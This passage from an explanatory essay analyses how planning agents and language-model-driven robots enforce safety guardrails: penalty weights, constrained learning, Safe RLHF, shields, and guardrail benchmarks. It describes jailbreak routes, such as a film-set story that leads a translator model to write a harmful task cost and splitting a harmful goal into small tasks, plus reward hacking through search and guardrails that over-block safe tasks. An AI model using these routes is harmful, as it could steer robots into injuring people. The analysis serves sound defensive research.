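A plan within the limit incurs no penalty. The penalty is "exact" if minimising the task cost plus the penalty gives the same answer as enforcing the limit. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces the idea to papers that Eremin and Zangwill published in 1966 and 1967.

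Whether a penalty is exact depends on the problem's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best achievable task cost falls as the limit loosens. Suppose a robot carrying tea would ideally move at 2 metres per second but has a limit of 1. If a is its speed and k is how much the user cares about speed, the planner minimises k(a − 2)² subject to a ≤ 1. The best allowed speed is 1, where going slightly faster would lower the task cost at a rate of 2k, so the multiplier is 2k.

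With a penalty weight of 10, the planner minimises

k(a − 2)² + 10 × max(0, a − 1)

At k = 1, raising the speed above the limit of 1 metre per second reduces the task cost at a rate of at most 2 and increases the penalty at a rate of 10, so the robot keeps to the limit. At k = 20, the task cost falls at a rate of 40 as the robot first exceeds the limit. Above the limit, the slope of the total cost is 40(a − 2) + 10, which is zero at a = 1.75. The total cost there is 1.25 + 7.5 = 8.75, compared with 20 at the limit, so the robot carries the tea at 1.75 metres per second.

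A weight of 10 enforces the limit up to k = 5, and a weight of 1,000 enforces it up to k = 500. If users can scale the task cost without bound, no finite weight enforces the limit for every goal.

In general, the weight must exceed the largest multiplier of any limit in the problem (Zhou and Lange, 2011, *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*). The two problems then have the same solutions, provided the costs and limits are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and some plan meets the limits with room to spare. Without convexity, the result covers only small changes to a plan, so a very different plan that breaks the limit might still have a lower total.

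The coffee robot has this difficulty because there are no plans in between its three. With a limit of 0.1 and a weight of 10 on the excess, pushing totals 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5 and squeezing past totals 2.8, so the robot squeezes past, which no ordinary weight could make it do. But when the coffee matters three times as much, the robot pushes, because pushing totals 3 + 4 = 7 and squeezing past totals 8.4.

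Some problems have no exact penalty. Burke shows that a finite weight can enforce the limit near a solution only if breaking the limit slightly reduces task cost by at most an amount proportional to the excess. If the saving grew with the square root of the excess, a weight of 10 would leave an excess of 0.0025 and a weight of 100 would leave 0.000025, but no finite weight would bring it to zero. Squaring the penalty causes a similar problem. In the tea example with k = 1, a weight of 10 then gives a speed of about 1.09.

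Engineers rarely know the multiplier in advance, so they are tempted to use very large weights, according to *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018). *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that such weights can themselves cause harm.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, limit the multiplier instead. They built a driving planner in which a neural network sets the weights of the task terms, much as LeCun's configurator would. These weights must add up to one at each predicted step, so the network can put more weight on speed and less on lane position but can't raise the task's total weight. A fixed penalty for leaving the road or hitting another car can then stay above the multipliers in practice. The network may still weight some steps more than others,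 but the same factor also multiplies the penalty at those steps.

On driving scenes from a dataset they had not trained on, these planners left the road 16–26% less often than the networks they had learned from. They still left it sometimes, so the penalty is best thought of as a guardrail stronger than an ordinary weight but weaker than a hard constraint.

### Limits on average harm

Researchers usually limit the average harm of an agent that learns habits by trial and error, because it has no list of plans to discard from. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. In it, the agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that minimizes average task cost while keeping average guardrail cost at or below a limit d.

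One way to find such a policy is to adjust the weight as the agent goes along. After each period of activity, the agent sets

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average guardrail cost in that period − d))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, so nobody has to guess it beforehand. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent which keeps doing this meets the limit on its long-run average with probability one. The proof assumes that the agent can find the best policy for each weight, that costs are bounded, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's true average.

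A limit on the long-run average still allows a lot of harm in the short run. Suppose the coffee robot can only wait or push, someone blocks it on every errand, and its limit is an average guardrail cost of 0.01 per errand, which allows one push in 50. Suppose η is 1 and the robot updates λ after each errand. In normal use, λ hovers just above 4, the point where pushing stops being worthwhile. If a user makes the coffee ten times as important, that point rises to 40. Each push raises λ by only 0.49, so the robot pushes more than 70 people in a row before it starts waiting again. If the user then restores the original importance, the robot pushes nobody for about 3,600 errands, which brings the average back to 0.01.

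A larger step size would reduce the number of consecutive pushes, but in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theorem it also loosens the bound on how far the agent's performance can fall below the best possible.

The agent also has to keep adjusting the weight after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as it can in the passage between them. The agent never visits one region if the weights favour the other, and has no reason to divide its time if they are equal. It moves back and forth only if the weights keep changing, so a developer who stopped the updates and shipped the last policy would lose the guarantee.

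Even so, an adaptive weight can be much easier to work with. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. Of those that exceeded it, the closest gave 74% accuracy. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive weight, 15 hit the target, with 84% accuracy. They concede that adaptive methods can oscillate, and that meeting a limit on training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data.

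### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of this method on a language model is *Safe RLHF* (2023), which used a model that is now long out of date. Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Ideally, every response would score below zero, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce in a neural network because the requirement covers every possible response, so most researchers limit the average score instead.

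When a limit applies to an average, good responses can offset bad ones. Nine good responses that score −1 each and one bad response that scores +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, adjusting λ during training. Harmful responses to their own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The team also added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions of the model, so the drop is not due to λ alone. They used GPT-4 to compare the method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive one.

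Later work tightened the limit or changed how training enforces it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that requires the model to meet the limit on average harm with high confidence. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) return to a fixed weight but apply it only to harm above the limit. As with the ceiling on task cost, their proof relies on a maximum, here the largest possible reward, R. If the weight is at least R/ε, the best policy's average harm exceeds the limit by at most ε.

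The bound is right for rewards between 0 and R, but the theorem also allows rewards down to −R. A harmful policy could then gain up to 2R, so the weight would have to be twice as large. In either case, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the models Pandit and colleagues trained, because they used a moderate weight without working out R.

All these methods except the one applied during text generation impose the limit through training, which only makes a model tend to respect it. The same is true of the reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which multiplies helpfulness by safety. A planner, by contrast, can check each plan against its limit before acting.

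### Safety first, then the task

A priority ordering ranks the costs instead of adding them. The planner first finds the lowest guardrail cost that any plan can achieve, then minimises task cost among the plans that achieve it. It never accepts more predicted harm to reduce task cost. Unlike a hard constraint, this method always returns a plan, so a self-driving car with no harmless option would take the least harmful one.

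The guarantee assumes that the search finds the lowest guardrail cost. It also assumes that ties are common, because the task matters only when two plans are equally safe, which they seldom are. If crossing the room has an average guardrail cost of 0.0005 and standing still has 0, a strict ordering leaves the robot standing still, just as an enormous weight on guardrail cost would.

The usual fix is to add a tolerance, so that the planner treats all guardrail costs below, say, 0.01 as equally good and picks the plan with the lowest task cost among those. This is a hard constraint with a sensible fallback, since the planner picks the plan with the lowest guardrail cost when none meets the constraint.

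### Barrier functions

Control engineers often apply limits to each movement instead of the whole plan. A control barrier function is a number that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For the robot with the tea, it could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre:

h = distance − 0.5

The engineer then requires that h never fall faster than a rate proportional to h. With a constant of 1 per second, a robot may approach someone at up to 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. At half a metre, it may not approach at all. If the robot starts safe and always obeys this rule, h never goes below zero.

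The rule filters the planner's movements. If the next movement obeys the rule, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest movement that does obey. The task cost isn't part of the rule, so an urgent goal can't change which movements pass.

The guarantee depends on the robot's ability to track where people are and predict how its own movements change the distance. A heavy robot can't change speed instantly, so its barrier function has to allow for braking. If someone walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the rule requires it to back away once they are within 1.5 metres, and a robot with a wall behind it can't. A barrier function guarantees safety only if every safe state has at least one allowed movement, and proving this for a kitchen full of people is much harder than writing down h.

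### JEPA-Shield

A shield is a separate check that rejects or replaces unsafe actions. It can check actions from any source, so in LeCun's design it could also cover the reactive policy, which acts without using the cost module.

In November 2026, *JEPA-Shield* by Kim, Yuceel and colleagues tested a shield on an agent close to the kind LeCun wants. The agent's world model is LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that LeCun helped to develop. A JEPA predicts a compact representation of the next image instead of its pixels. The agent uses overhead images to park a simulated vehicle. It must not hit anything, leave the permitted area or, with a trailer attached, jackknife.

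These limits concern positions and angles, which the world model's representations don't encode explicitly. Kim and colleagues therefore left the world model unchanged and trained two more networks. One converts the predicted representations into the vehicle's future positions, and the other marks the unsafe areas in the current image.

Predicted positions can be wrong, so the shield adds a margin using a method called conformal prediction. Kim and colleagues took 1,000 recorded drives not used in training, scaled the prediction errors to make different measurements comparable, and found the largest error in each drive. They sorted these 1,000 errors from smallest to largest and took the 951st, which should cover at least 95% of new drives of the same kind. This gives a tube of possible positions around each predicted path, and a plan passes only if every position in the tube is safe. For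 a tractor with a trailer, a small uncertainty about the angle between them can make the tube much wider.

The shield then checks each candidate plan in blocks of 0.2 seconds, testing after each block whether the vehicle could still brake to a safe stop. It keeps the plan up to the last block that passes and replaces the rest with braking. The planner averages the shielded candidates, giving more weight to those with low task costs. The shield checks the combined plan again, because an average of two safe paths around an obstacle may go through it. The vehicle carries out one block and plans again.

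The tests had 96 parking tasks in each of three settings: a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic copy of a real car park. The table shows how often the vehicle parked within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of the target without breaking a limit.

| Method | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without the error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
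| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Large penalty on predicted lack of clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

With the full shield, no vehicle broke a limit in any of the 288 runs. In 33 runs, the vehicle failed to reach its target but did no damage, so the success rates measure usefulness, not safety. Without the shield, the tractor-trailer broke a limit in 34.4% of runs. Without the error margin, vehicles again broke limits in the first two settings.

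The version with a large penalty is the closest thing here to a guardrail weight, and it broke a limit in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of runs. It also used a different and probably less accurate prediction of danger, so the comparison isn't clean. The fairest comparison is between the full shield and no shield, where the shield improved both safety and success. These two goals often aligned, because a jackknifed lorry can't park.

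Zero violations in 288 runs is a strong result but doesn't exclude a small risk. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none.

Kim and colleagues prove that a vehicle that follows one plan to the end without replanning has at least a 95% probability of meeting its limits at the end of every block. But the vehicles in the tests replanned after every block. One tractor-trailer took 127 blocks, or 25.4 seconds, to park. Over that many plans, a 5% risk for each gives no useful bound on the risk of the whole manoeuvre.

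The proof also assumes that a safe braking manoeuvre exists at the start, that obstacles stay still, and that the map of unsafe areas is conservative. The most doubtful assumption for an agent with demanding users is that new plans resemble the recorded drives. The recordings came from expert drivers and controllers, whereas the planner searches hundreds of candidate plans for one with a low task cost. It may therefore favour plans that look good because the prediction is wrong.

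Kim and colleagues did not test the shield with hostile goals. Every goal was a parking space, and although the exact spaces were new to the agent, nobody chose one to make a collision attractive or raised the task cost to see whether the shield still worked. The shield's checks don't use the task cost, so there is good reason to expect it to withstand a goal that is merely more urgent. A goal that leads the planner into situations where its predictions fail would be a harder test.

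### Where the trade-off returns

Somebody has to choose the threshold. A limit of 0.1 lets the coffee robot squeeze past people, and a limit of 0.5 lets it push them. Within the limit, the planner ignores differences in guardrail cost, so the robot will accept a guardrail cost of 0.1 instead of 0.02 to save a second. A designer can fix this by adding an ordinary weight on guardrail cost below the limit, so that the planner trades it off against task cost but still can't exceed the limit. If the configurator can set a different threshold for each task, the user may be able to influence that threshold, much as with the weights.

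A limit on each plan also gives every task a fresh allowance of harm. A user who breaks one harmful goal into ten small tasks gets ten allowances, much like a jailbreaker who splits a request into steps. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a way to prevent this within a task by including the harm so far in the agent's state, so the agent can tell how much of its allowance is left. To prevent it across tasks, someone would have to carry the total over from one task to the next and decide when to reset it.

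When outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to choose an acceptable probability of harm. The same paper distinguishes limits on average harm, on the worst few outcomes, on the chance of exceeding a threshold, and on every possible outcome. The last is the safest, but it would stop the coffee robot from working, as planning for the worst case did. JEPA-Shield accepts a 5% chance of a prediction error outside its tube. Lowering that chance widens the tube, which rules out more parking manoeuvres, and requires more data. With 1,000 recorded drives, the method can handle probabilities down to about 0.1%. For one in a million, Kim and colleagues would need 999,999 drives. With fewer, the tube becomes infinitely wide and no plan passes.

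Sometimes no plan meets the limit, for example when a child runs out in front of the robot. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) points out that a planner with hard constraints then has no action to give, so the machine needs a backup controller. The common alternative is to add a slack variable, which measures how far a plan breaks the limit, and penalise it. The planner can then always act, but a large enough task cost can outweigh the penalty even when a safe plan exists. One defence is Hartmann and Naghizadeh's fixed total for the task weights. Another is a priority ordering, in which the planner first minimises the slack and only then considers the task.

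The backup action also reflects a judgment about which harms matter. JEPA-Shield stops the vehicle, which is good in a car park but terrible on a railway crossing. Stopping counts as safe only if the guardrail leaves out what happens to people who needed the task done. A robot carrying the adrenaline injector would stay behind a bystander if it had a hard constraint on pushing, but might get through if pushing had an ordinary weight. The designer could allow a higher threshold in emergencies, but a user could then invent an emergency.

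## How a user's words become a task cost

A planner cannot directly score a user's words, such as a claim about an invented emergency. Some component first has to translate the request into something the planner can score, such as a target state, a cost function or a set of weights. Depending on that component, a request might change the target, the scale of the task cost (how much a miss counts), the deadline, or the guardrail's share of the total cost.

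### Goal images

The simplest translator is an encoder like the cup-moving robot's, which lets the planner measure how far a predicted state is from a picture of the goal. The user chooses little besides the target, because the distance formula sets the scale of the task cost and the engineer's planning horizon acts as the deadline. The user can't plead urgency in a picture, but can still supply one that shows a colleague's cup on the user's desk.

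Pictures are awkward to provide. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded World Model* that somebody has to photograph the finished scene before the robot has done the work. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, one existing planner needs two intermediate pictures as well as the final one.

Two places can also look similar in pictures when the route between them is long. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* describes a test in which a ball had to go through a doorway to reach the next room. A spot just across the wall from the goal looked nearly right, so the plain distance gave it a low cost, and the planner reached only 27 of 50 goals. The researchers then used the planner's own attempts to train a small extra network to usually rate later moments of a successful run as closer to the goal, and the planner reached 49.

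*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a cost to predict the number of steps between two states. On recorded runs of a pushing task, this cost had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order of steps, compared with 0.65 for plain distance. The learned cost is measured in steps, so a goal 40 steps away has a cost of about 40. A designer who switches to it from plain distance therefore has to choose the guardrail weight again.

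### Sentences as goals

Users can describe a goal more easily than they can supply a picture of it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model that also predicts a series of intermediate states from an instruction and the current image. The planner's cost is lower when its plan passes close to each of these states, and the model predicts a new series every time the planner replans. The model learns these states from recorded demonstrations, so the instruction mostly selects among behaviors that appear in them.

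Li and colleagues compute the task cost without a target state. A network trained to match videos with descriptions turns both the instruction and the predicted future into lists of numbers. The task cost is the negative cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is lower when they point in more similar directions. In a simulated test with unfamiliar instructions and images, their planner completed 87% of 288 tasks, compared with an average of 22% for ten models that go straight from images and instructions to actions.

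Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, so under this method a harmful plan's task cost can be at most 2 lower than another plan's, however desperately the user words the request. But the user still fully controls the target. If the instruction describes an accident, the predicted future that looks most like that accident gets the lowest task cost.

Sentences can be less precise than pictures. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) tested both on the same simulated scenes. Navigation tasks succeeded 84% of the time with sentences and 100% with pictures. A single sentence was rarely enough to get an object pushed into place. Splitting each push into a sequence of sentences raised success on the harder tasks from 4% to 25%, about the same rate as with pictures.

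In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), the scorer is a language model that takes the goal and the predicted events as input and rates how well they match. The user's wording therefore enters the cost calculation directly, so a cleverly written goal might change a plan's score even if the predicted outcome stays the same.

### Language models that write the cost

A language model can also write the mathematics. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes ReKep, a system in which a model writes requirements for how points on objects should relate to one another, both at intermediate goals and along the way. A solver then finds a movement that meets them. For a cup of tea, the requirements might be that the rim stays level and the base ends up on the table.

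This route can give the user the most control. The function the model writes can include the target, the penalty for failure and the deadline, and none of these has an upper limit unless an engineer adds one.

Some systems let the model write the constraints as well as the cost. *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, NARRATE, in which a language model writes both for each step of a task. If the rule against hitting people is one of those constraints, a prompt that makes the task urgent could also lead the model to leave the rule out. The tracked robot in *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) has a similar arrangement, but keeps fixed bounds on its motor commands. The model's changes stay in force until new guidance arrives, so a permissive setting meant for one slope could still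 apply on the next.

In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) have the model write only the cost. The planner then minimises that cost within constraints the designers set beforehand. Wang and colleagues argue that the robot will therefore respect the constraints even if the model makes things up or an attacker misleads it.

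That is right as long as the planner can always find a permitted plan, but one that plans only a short way ahead may reach a position with no safe way out. In their tests with a simulated car, a planner that looked ten steps ahead succeeded in 80% of runs. When they also required every plan to end in a state from which the car could stay safe indefinitely, it succeeded in every run. For a simulated arm carrying coffee, the same requirement raised successes from 3 of 15 to 11 of 15. The arm relied on a learned estimate of which states were safe, so the formal guarantee no longer held. These tests used simple distances as costs and did not include an attack on a language model.

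### Language models that plan

Many robots have no separate task cost. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), a model that handles text and images plans the task itself and passes numbers describing each movement to a low-level controller. Without corrections from users, this worked 54% of the time across 31 real tabletop tasks, compared with 35% for the best alternative.

The user's words go straight to the component that makes the plan, so they can affect the target, the order of the steps and how carefully the robot acts. An engineer can add a check on the finished plan, but cannot read out separate task and guardrail costs to compare.

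### Setting the weights by conversation

LeCun's configurator would set the weights of the cost terms for each task. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a similar system for a simulated car. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the passenger's words and a description of the traffic, then gives each of six cost terms a whole number from 1 to 10. One term is the predicted risk of collision, and the others cover speed, steering, smoothness and staying in lane. The system divides each number by the average of the six and multiplies the result by a value that experts chose for that term. The language model also sets the target speed, but it cannot change a second collision penalty, which is very large and applies when the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 5%.

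When a passenger insisted that they were very late, the model gave speed a weight of 8 and collision risk a weight of 5. It set the target speed to 20 metres per second, compared with 10 for a passenger who felt dizzy. The system told the late passenger that the car would "still keep an eye on safety", but the ratio of the adjustable collision weight to the speed weight was five-eighths of the ratio the experts had chosen.

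Dividing by the average doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the ratios between the six weights unchanged, but it does stop the weights from growing without limit relative to the fixed penalty. If one term gets a 10 and the others get 1, the average is 2.5, so that term's weight is four times the experts' value, which is the maximum. This protection has two gaps. The target speed isn't part of the scheme, and raising it increases the cost of driving slowly. The printed prompt also lets the model choose 0, which would switch a term off.

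In another test, the researchers gave the model a description of a car that had already joined a motorway, including the sentence "No immediate collision risk is present." They used the resulting weights for the whole merge, and the car crashed before completing it. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explain that the description led the system to give collision risk too little priority. The collision weight was at the experts' usual value, but the speed weight had gone up by 40% and the penalty on hard acceleration had gone down by 40%. The fixed penalty didn't prevent the crash, and the paper doesn't explain why.

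Before any change takes effect, the passenger has to approve a plain-language summary of it. This is a sensible way to catch misunderstandings, but it doesn't protect anyone when the passenger wants the dangerous version.

### How a persuasive story reaches the planner

A language model that translates requests into task costs gets the same kind of training as a chat model, so it has the same competing objectives. Suppose a user asks a warehouse robot to pull a shelf down on a person, and the model refuses. The user then says that this is a film set and the person is a dummy. If the model accepts this, it writes a task cost that decreases as the shelf tips over.

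The jailbreak doesn't have to work on the planner, because the planner receives the task cost without the story or any of the wording that might have raised suspicion. It then searches hundreds of plans for the most effective way to bring down the shelf.

A guardrail that the translator can't change could still stop this. The harm function scores the predicted outcome, so if the camera shows a person under the shelf and the world model predicts that the shelf will land on them, mentioning a film set doesn't change the score. A hard constraint would reject the plan, but an ordinary guardrail weight might not, because the translator could also assign a very large cost to failing the task. Neither would catch a harm that the function doesn't measure, such as a robot following somebody around and filming them, which may involve no dangerous movement.

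*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail built on this separation. Its designer writes general rules in advance, such as not harming anyone. A language model that never sees the user's request uses these rules and the robot's map to write precise constraints for the scene. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against those constraints.

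In simulations, the strongest attack got an unguarded robot to carry out 92.3% of harmful tasks. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3% and still let the robot complete every safe task. When the attacker could see the guardrail's internal state and adapt to it, the robot carried out 5.2% of harmful tasks. The remaining failures occurred when the safety model wrote the wrong constraints, for instance by not treating a hammer as a possible weapon. RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map, so it writes no constraint about a person until the robot has detected them.

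### A benchmark of guardrails

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared RoboGuard with five other guardrails on the same agents. An embodied agent acts in a physical or simulated world. These agents did household tasks in a simulator, with either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 writing their actions. Both models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

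The researchers used 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, which covered ten kinds of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. They disguised the unsafe tasks with five attacks. Three used fixed methods, which were an invented setting, an instruction to produce the steps regardless of any refusal, and harmless-sounding wording. The other two were automated. One searched for text to add to the request, and the other used a language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

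The guardrails make their decisions in different ways:

- AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules. RoboGuard and RoboSafe also enforce rules, but use a language model to adapt them to the situation.
- Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. They can check either the request or the finished plan.
- MADRA has several language-model agents debate whether the request is dangerous before the robot starts planning.

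The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged over the five attacks. The two classifiers are the versions that read only the text of the request. The last column comes from the tests with GPT-4o and excludes the time the robot spent planning and acting.

| Guardrail | Intervened on unsafe tasks | Harm still occurred | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Time added per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
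| None | – | 41.9% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | 20.1% | 31.6% | 3.7% | 0.0 s |
| RoboGuard | 7.3% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.6 s |
| RoboSafe | 77.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.8 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 59.7% | 17.7% | 2.7% | under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | 67.9% | 17.5% | 18.1% | under 1 s |
| MADRA | 52.1% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.7 s |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but left the robot unable to complete most safe tasks. With GPT-4o, it cut harmful outcomes from 47.7% to 5.8% but wrongly blocked 91% of safe tasks. The robot completed only 11.3% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. Llama Guard balanced safety and task completion much better, though harm still occurred in more than one in six unsafe attempts.

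RoboGuard did far worse here than in its designers' own tests. Those tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, mostly involving where a wheeled robot went and whom it endangered, and RoboGuard's three general rules probably suit those behaviours better than hazards such as kitchen fires. Its figures here are also hard to reconcile, because a guardrail that intervened on 7.3% of attempts could hardly have reduced harm by 18 percentage points. The benchmark may have counted an attempt as missed when RoboGuard made the agent revise its plan and then let the new plan through.

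When the classifiers also received the robot's camera image, both let more attacks through but wrongly blocked fewer safe tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-looking kitchen makes a dangerous request seem safer.

These results bear only indirectly on LeCun's design. The agents are language models with added checks, and none of them searches for the plan with the lowest total cost, so the benchmark cannot test the weight given to a guardrail. It shows how readily a language model can turn a disguised request into harmful actions, which is the main worry about using one as a translator. RoboSafe also shows that a separate check on actions can be badly calibrated even when it uses information about the robot's surroundings.

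### Limiting what the user can set

The safest arrangement lets the translator set the goal but not the guardrail weights, the hard limits or the robot's estimate of the world. Users then can't lower a guardrail's weight by telling the robot a story. The drawback is that the robot is just as cautious when the story is true, such as when a nurse has a real emergency.

Fixed weights also need a ceiling on the task cost, like the one in Li and colleagues' cosine score. But that score has no separate setting for importance or lateness, so a user who needs one delivery much more than another has no reliable way to tell the planner.

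A designer can also restrict the goals. In Rickenbach and colleagues' system, the user's words only set the weights on a fixed collection of cost features, which the system learned to use from demonstrations. The constraints also come from demonstrations, and the user's words can't change them. The system compares each step with the steps people have demonstrated, and if it can't find a plan made of familiar steps after five tries, it refuses the task.

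This worked well on familiar jobs. The robot wiped a pan successfully in 94% of runs, compared with 62% for NARRATE, and was slightly worse at stacking cubes (88% against 92%). But the demonstrations covered sideways movements of only 4 to 12 centimetres. When asked to open a drawer by 5 or 10 centimetres, the robot opened it by 5.8 and 8.9, and it refused a request for 15. The check also measures familiarity, not safety, so moving something 5 centimetres to the right counts as a familiar step even if there is a lit candle in the way.

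A designer could also restrict the plans. For pick-and-place tasks, Li and colleagues' robot generates 16 possible movements without using the instruction, then uses the instruction to choose between them. A designer could remove the dangerous movements before the user's words affect the choice. But the robot couldn't carry out even a reasonable request if its generator hadn't proposed a suitable movement.

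Permission to change a setting can also depend on who is asking instead of what they say. A hospital might let any patient choose the robot's goal, let a nurse with a badge switch it to an emergency limit, and let only the manufacturer change the harm function. A patient then couldn't get the emergency limit by inventing an emergency, but also couldn't get it in a real one if nobody with a badge was nearby.

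## When the harm estimate is wrong

Controlling who can change a guardrail's weight or limit helps only if the guardrail function scores harm correctly. In the coffee machine example, pushing past someone has a fixed guardrail cost of 0.5. A real robot would have to estimate that number, using a learned world model to predict the outcome and a learned scorer to estimate how harmful that outcome would be. The world model might wrongly predict that the person will step aside, or the scorer might not recognise someone in a mascot costume as a person.

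Engineers can write formulas for some harms, such as contact force, but nobody has a formula for distress. Even for contact force, the predicted value still comes from the world model. Making the guardrail function immutable prevents tampering but also preserves its mistakes.

A wrong estimate causes a different failure from a badly chosen weight. When the user makes the coffee three times as important, the robot predicts a harm of 0.5 but pushes anyway because the task outweighs it. With a wrong estimate, the robot pushes because it predicts almost no harm. An engineer who printed both costs would spot the first failure, but the second plan would look harmless.

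### How search selects mistakes

A mistake that is rare for any one plan becomes likely when the planner compares many plans. Suppose the robot compares several ways of pushing past the person. Each has a true harm of 0.5 and saves the same task cost, so the planner ranks the one with the lowest estimated harm highest. The scorer's estimate for each plan is 0.5 plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15. The estimates are therefore correct on average, and about two thirds of them fall between 0.35 and 0.65.

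The lowest of n estimates is, on average,

0.5 − 0.15 × m(n)

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

The table uses λ = 10. Pushing saves 2 units of task cost, so the robot pushes if the harm estimate falls below 0.2. The last column applies to a planner with a hard limit of 0.1 instead of a weight.

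| Ways of pushing considered | Average lowest estimate | Weighted cost of that harm | Chance that the robot pushes | Chance that a push passes the hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 90% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | over 99% | 98% |

With an accurate estimate, the robot would always wait. Raising λ is a poor remedy for an inaccurate one. At the unrounded estimate of 0.014 for 1,000 plans, λ would have to be about 145 to cancel a saving of 2. In about a third of searches over 1,000 plans, the lowest estimate is zero or less, so no value of λ is high enough.

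The calculation assumes that the robot correctly estimates the harm of waiting as 0. If there were 1,000 ways of waiting, with errors of the same kind, the lowest-scoring one would also look less harmful than it is, and the gap between waiting and pushing would stay at about 0.5. But harm scores usually can't go below zero, so the errors that can make a harmful plan look harmless can't improve a harmless plan's score. The result also depends on large errors being possible. If no estimate were ever wrong by more than 0.2, every push would score at least 0.3, however long the robot searched.

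The errors of similar plans are unlikely to be independent, because one network scores them all. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average lowest estimate becomes

0.5 − 0.15 × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

With ρ = 0.75, the lowest of 1,000 estimates averages 0.26, and the robot pushes about a third of the time instead of almost always. With perfect correlation, searching longer makes no difference, and the robot pushes about 2% of the time. But in those cases every way of pushing looks safe, so comparing more of them doesn't reveal the error.

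*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) relates this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper describes cases in which choosing more strictly by an imperfect score first improves the true result and then worsens it. A longer search can also keep improving the result, so experiments are needed to find out how much damage it does in practice.

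### Planners that searched too long

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (November 2026) tested planners on published world models, including LeWorldModel, which JEPA-Shield protects. The task cost was the distance from a picture of the goal. In the main tests, the planner searched the way the cup-moving robot's planner did, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the plan in a simulator to see how well it actually worked.

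The tasks were going through a door to the other side of a wall, moving a cube with a robot arm, and travelling between two rooms. The table gives the share of problems solved, except in the third column of figures, which shows how often the final plan failed on a problem that an earlier plan had solved.

| Task | Best round | Round 30 | Solved, then lost | Round 30 with a consistency check |
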